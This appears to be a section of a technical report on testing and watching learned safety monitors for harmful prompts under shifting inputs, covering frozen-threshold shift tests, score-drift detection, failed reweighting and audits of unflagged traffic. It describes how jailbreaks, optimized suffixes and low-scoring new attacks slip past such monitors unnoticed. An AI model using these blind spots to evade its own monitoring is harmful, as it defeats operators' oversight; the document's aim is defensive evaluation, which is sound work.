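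Most harmful traffic probably mixes users who have found a reliable way past the monitor with users who haven't. If the first group sends a share a of the traffic, and the monitor misses a share e of the rest, the miss rate is a + (1 − a)e. With a = 20 percent and e = 1 percent, it is 20.8 percent. An operator can cover this case with a total variation set of radius a, and stating a openly is more honest than presenting a small radius as protection against attack. But the first group may well send the most dangerous requests, so the average could matter less than what happens to that 20 percent. For that group, the number of attempts a skilled person needs to find a miss is more useful than any miss rate, because limits on attempts and account bans can stop an attacker before they find one.

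## Testing and watching a learned monitor under changed inputs

Nobody can know in advance how much the inputs will change. But an evaluator can measure how well the monitor performs under changes that have already happened, and an operator can watch for new ones while the monitor runs.

### A shift test with a frozen threshold

A shift test treats one part of the labelled data as if it were future traffic:

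1. Divide the labelled items by source, time period, language or type of harm.
2. Set one whole group aside. Choose the threshold τ on the rest, and train the monitor only on the rest if possible.
3. Freeze τ and score the group.
4. Report the group's miss rate and false alarm rate separately, each with a confidence interval and its difference from the rate on ordinary test items.
5. Repeat with every other group.

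The evaluator has to hold out whole groups because a random split puts near-copies of the same item in both the training and test sets. If the group is a type of harm, it contains no harmless items, so the evaluator also has to hold out harmless look-alikes on the same topic. If the monitor is a finished product from another company, the evaluator can't remove a group from its training data. The test then covers only the threshold, and its result may be too optimistic.

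The third step is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose scores are normally distributed with mean 0 for harmless items and mean 4 for harmful items, both with standard deviation 1. In a new language, every score is one point lower.

| | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original language, τ = 2.33 | 4.7% | 1% |
| New language, same τ | 25% | 0.04% |
| New language, refitted τ = 1.33 | 4.7% | 1% |

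With the frozen threshold, the miss rate rises fivefold while the false alarm rate improves, so an operator who looks only at false alarms would see an improvement. Refitting τ on the new language hides the failure completely, and it uses labels that the operator would not have had when the new traffic arrived. AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate also hide the failure, because neither keeps the old threshold. This is how the false alarm rate of the probe that Shire and Kim tested could rise from 1 percent to 15 percent with almost no change in AUROC. The refitted figures are still worth reporting next to the frozen ones, since they show whether a new threshold would be enough or the monitor needs retraining.

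Evaluators should measure the increase in errors on changed inputs from the error rate on ordinary items, not from the limit used in calibration. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) calibrated an image classifier so that, with 95 percent confidence, no more than 5 percent of its accepted predictions would be wrong. On ordinary test images, the error rate among accepted predictions was 2.05 percent, so it could more than double without exceeding the limit. *ShiftGuard* did not test changed inputs. It covers one training run on clean images and proposes freezing the thresholds and testing them on corrupted images as a next step. The amount of calibration data mattered even without a shift. With the best simple score, the system accepted 85 percent of images after calibration on 1,000 images and 71 percent after calibration on 250. A more complicated score met the limit with 1,000 calibration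 images, but no threshold did with 250.

### Do calibrated limits hold after a transfer?

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, froze thresholds in this way for a system that detects cars in laser scans of the road (LiDAR). The system rejects detections that look too uncertain, and the limit applies to the average share of wrong detections among those it accepts. They chose each threshold with Learn then Test under one condition and tested it under another. The conditions differed in object distance (near or far), weather (clear or rainy), or data set, with a separate detector for each of the two data sets. Each test could show that the limit holds, show that it fails, or be inconclusive.

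Patel and Jung reached a decision in 168 of 240 tests when they counted every scan as an independent item. With a 10 percent limit, thresholds calibrated on near objects or in clear weather often failed on far objects or in rain, while transfers in the opposite direction held. With a 1 percent limit, the thresholds that held after a transfer accepted at most 29 percent of the correct detections. This resembles a monitor that keeps its miss rate low by raising alarms on most harmless items.

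Consecutive scans can be half a second apart and show the same cars, so they can't be treated as independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, they could decide only 5 of the 240 tests, and the limit held in all five. A 1 percent limit requires at least 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold and 368 to test it, but the larger data set had only 150. The failures are probably still real, since they reappeared when each recording was used only for calibration or only for testing, but there are too few recordings to establish them at the stated confidence. Text monitors have the same problem when a test set contains many versions of a few attacks.

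AUROC was a poor guide here as well. It rose slightly from clear weather to rain, from 0.844 to 0.856, while the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones went from 9 to 17 percent. The threshold still rejected nearly the same shares of correct and wrong detections, but rain produced more wrong detections. A limit on the miss rate would still have been met in rain, because a miss rate does not depend on the base rate, but not after the move between data sets. There the uncertainty scores shifted, and the old threshold accepted about 25 percent of the wrong detections instead of 8 percent, even though AUROC rose from 0.749 to 0.905.

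Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested language models that choose from a list of options, such as where to route a customer's message, and decline to answer when the risk of error seems too high. They calibrated the rule for declining so that at most 10 percent of the answers would be wrong, then changed the inputs in nine ways, including new topics, new option lists and requests that fit no option. Three training runs per model, each tested under all nine changes, gave 27 tests per model.

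| Rule for declining | Violations, Qwen3-0.6B | Violations, Qwen3-4B | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, Learn then Test | 15 | 5 | 43% and 56% |
| Conformal sets of options | 14 | 9 | 54% and 74% |
| Learned risk score, Learn then Test | 5 | 3 | 38% and 56% |
| Full method with drift detection | 4 | 6 | 33% and 60% |

The first and third rows use the same statistical procedure at the same 90 percent confidence, so most of the difference between them comes from the quality of the score. Violations by the conformal sets are less surprising, because those sets have a different guarantee, that they contain the correct option. At a 5 percent limit, the full method had no violations, but only because it declined nearly all the shifted inputs, answering 0 percent with the smaller model and 1.4 percent with the larger.

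Under some shifts, no threshold worked well. On two tasks with many options, even the most confident 5 percent of the smaller model's answers were wrong 30 to 60 percent of the time. When Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option, so that every answer was wrong, the learned score still let the smaller model answer 64 percent of the items and the larger one 83 percent.

Neither study involved a safety monitor. Attackers respond to the threshold, unlike rain, and labeling every car in a scan is easier than finding every harmful prompt in a day's traffic. Both limits also apply to the error rate among accepted items, which depends on how common errors are overall. The results support testing a frozen threshold under each expected condition, but they can't be used to estimate how often a text monitor would exceed its limit on misses.

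### Detecting change from the scores alone

Once a monitor is running, the cheapest thing to watch is the distribution of its scores, because this needs no labels. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried this with four text monitors: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two much smaller classifiers, a fine-tuned DeBERTa and Text-Moderation. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 items of one of five kinds:

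- paraphrases of harmful prompts
- prompts in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore
- harmful passages inside long harmless texts
- jailbreaks from public collections
- harmful prompts with a suffix that a computer had optimized against a classifier

A detector compared the most recent 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and gave a warning when the gap passed a level that harmless streams rarely reach. The 800 runs used 20 random seeds and two window lengths.

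The detector gave a warning in all 800 runs. Leong counts a detection as valid only if the warning came after the change and a parallel stream of harmless prompts caused none. In 694 runs, or 86.8 percent, the detection was valid, and the other 106 failed because of false warnings. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 prompts, though it depended on the combination of monitor and change. Using Llama Guard's scores, the detector took 94 prompts to detect the switch to Singlish but 28 to detect the suffixes. Using DeBERTa's, it took 32 and 37.

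These figures do not show that the detector can find a failing monitor. Each stream goes from all harmless to mostly harmful prompts, so a perfect monitor's scores would also rise and set off the warning. Leong notes that the alarm responds to the change in class mix as well as to the new wording, and that the study measures changes in scores, not losses of accuracy. In the third kind of stream, the software also cut each text after 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 items. The detector can also make the opposite and worse error of missing a failure. If a monitor gives a new attack the same low scores as ordinary traffic, its score distribution hardly changes, and the detector gives no warning.

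Real traffic also contains far less harm than these streams. In a simulation with DeBERTa, about 20 percent of the traffic had to change before the KS detector detected the change in at least 80 percent of runs. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4 percent and took about 930 items. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, harmful items would have to become 400 times as common to reach even 4 percent of traffic. A score detector on ordinary traffic therefore mostly monitors the harmless items.

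That is still useful for false alarms, provided the detector is calibrated on representative normal traffic. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including programming and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent. Recalibrating on a representative mixture lowered it to 2.6 percent.

Detectors that look at the monitor's verdicts have a similar limitation. A test by Saeed and colleagues compares how often the model picks each option with the usual frequencies. It detected 95 to 99 percent of changes in how common the correct options were. The changed data came from an easier task, so the smaller model's accuracy was about 90 percent, compared with 78.5 percent on its ordinary mixture of tasks, and the change did not call for action.

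### When reweighting fails silently

After a warning, Leong's system reweights the calibration items by density ratios to adapt to the change. It estimates the ratios with a logistic classifier that compares the embeddings of old and new items, which are the lists of 768 to 4,096 numbers the monitors use to represent each text. It keeps the weights between 0.1 and 10.

For three of the four monitors (Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma), the logistic classifier separated old and new items perfectly. It therefore classified every calibration item as unlike the new traffic and gave each the minimum weight of 0.1. Because these weights were equal, the reweighting had no effect. The effective sample size stayed at the full 300 items, which an operator could easily mistake for a good sign.

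Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the items vary most, partly restored coverage. Coverage is the share of items whose correct label the system still treats as possible, and the target was 90 percent. On the public jailbreaks, it rose from 55.5 to 88.5 percent for Llama Guard and from 69 to 89.5 percent for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 dimensions, and both monitors' weights collapsed at 128. Leong measured these two monitors' recovery only on the jailbreaks, and Llama Guard's effective sample size fell to about 20. DeBERTa's weights had not collapsed, and its coverage rose from 39.5 to 78.5 percent on paraphrases but by only 2 points on the suffixes.

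Higher coverage doesn't necessarily mean better detection, because the system can raise coverage by treating both labels as possible and passing the item on. Leong did not measure how often that happened. The assumption behind the weights, that only the inputs change, also did not hold, because the calibration items were all harmless and the new items were all harmful.

An operator can look for this kind of collapse by testing the logistic classifier on items it has not seen. In a control experiment, Leong randomly split one set of ordinary texts in two. For Text-Moderation, the logistic classifier told the halves apart with 94 percent accuracy on its training items but did no better than chance on new ones, because it had memorized the training items.

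### Tracking the error rate itself

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a warning should depend on the errors and ignore changes that do not increase them. Their method needs labels for at least some items, though these may arrive late or in batches. It works as follows:

1. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the average loss in the original test.
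2. Choose how much deterioration is tolerable.
3. After each new labelled item, update a lower confidence bound on the average loss in use.
4. Give a warning when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

The lower bound has to hold at all times simultaneously, because every check is another chance of a false warning. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method keeps the probability of ever giving a false warning at or below a chosen δ, even if the inputs keep drifting.

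Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, track an imaginary gambler's wealth, as the method of Almeida and colleagues does, but here the gambler bets that the losses will exceed the limit ε. The wealth starts at 1, and each labelled item multiplies it by

1 + λ(loss − ε),

where λ is the size of the bet and may depend only on earlier items. If the expected loss stays within the limit, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

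Take a limit of 5 percent on the miss rate, δ = 0.05 and λ = 3. A miss multiplies the wealth by 1 + 3 × 0.95 = 3.85 and a catch by 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.85. The operator gives a warning at a wealth of 20. Suppose the monitor misses the third, seventh and ninth of nine harmful items:

| Harmful item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | catch | catch | miss | catch | catch | catch | miss | catch | miss |
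| Wealth | 0.85 | 0.72 | 2.78 | 2.36 | 2.01 | 1.71 | 6.58 | 5.59 | 21.5 |

The ninth item triggers the warning. If the true miss rate has risen to 20 percent, a warning takes about 25 labelled harmful items on average. If it has only doubled to 10 percent, λ = 3 is too large a bet, because losses on catches outweigh gains on misses. With λ = 1 the wealth grows, but a warning takes about 150 harmful items. Timans and colleagues therefore allow the bet to change as results come in.

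Both methods are slow to detect a problem that starts late. If a monitor misses 5 percent of the first 1,000 harmful items and 20 percent of later ones, its overall miss rate takes another 500 items to reach 10 percent. In the betting method, a gambler who lost nearly all their money while the monitor was working well also has to win it back. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every step and gives a warning as soon as any test does. The guarantee then covers the average time until a false warning, rather than the chance of ever giving one.

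### Auditing items that raised no alarm

Timans and colleagues assume that the correct label becomes known after every decision. For a safety monitor, this is nearly true for alarms, if people review them, but not for misses. If the operator labels only items that raised an alarm, every harmful item with a label is one the monitor caught. The gambler's wealth can then only fall, so the test never gives a warning, however many harmful items the monitor misses.

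The operator can track the false alarm rate easily by counting alarms, since nearly all alarms are false when harm is rare. To estimate the miss rate, people have to check a random sample of the items that raised no alarm. In the million-item service, 1 item in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor misses 10 percent of those, so 1 item in 100,000 is a miss. People would have to audit an average of about 100,000 unflagged items to find one. A team that checks 1,000 a day would need more than three months.

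Even then, the result is weak evidence. An audit of 100,000 items has a 37 percent chance of finding no misses, in which case the 95 percent upper bound is about 30 misses a day. Given the 90 harmful items that the monitor catches, that bound corresponds to a miss rate of up to 25 percent.

Random audits would also be slow to reveal a sudden failure. If the monitor began to miss every harmful item, the betting test, with its limit set to the equivalent of a 20 percent miss rate, would need about 45,000 audited items to raise a warning. At 1,000 a day, that would take a month and a half. The operator would notice much sooner that confirmed catches had fallen from 90 a day to zero, but couldn't tell from that count alone whether the monitor had stopped catching attacks or people had stopped sending them.

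Stratified sampling makes audits more productive. The operator divides the unflagged items into bands by score and checks a larger share of the bands where misses are more likely. The estimate then corrects for the unequal shares:

estimated misses = Σ over bands (items in the band × share of audited items that are harmful).

Suppose 8 of the 10 daily misses are among the 10,000 items just below the threshold, and the team can check 10,000 items.

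| Score band | Items | Misses | Audited | Misses found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below τ | 10,000 | 8 | 5,000 | 4 |
| All lower scores | 980,000 | 2 | 5,000 | 0.01 |

A simple random sample of the same size would find 0.1 misses on average, so stratifying finds 40 times as many. Stratifying works well for near misses, which also help most in choosing a new threshold.

The audit fails for misses that the monitor confidently scores as harmless. If the 5,000 audits in the lower band find nothing, the upper bound for that band is still about 590 misses a day, even though the true number is 2. A successful new attack may well score low enough to fall in this band. Checking even fewer low-scoring items would make the audit look more productive but would raise the upper bound.

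The operator can divide the lower band again using something other than the monitor's own score, such as the verdict of a different kind of monitor. If this second monitor had a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, it would send reviewers about 1,000 of the 980,000 low-scoring items each day, along with any attacks it caught that the first monitor had missed. Reviewers could manage that many, but this check cannot find attacks that both monitors miss. A random sample of the remaining items is the only part of the audit that can reveal those, so the sampling should continue even if it finds nothing for months.
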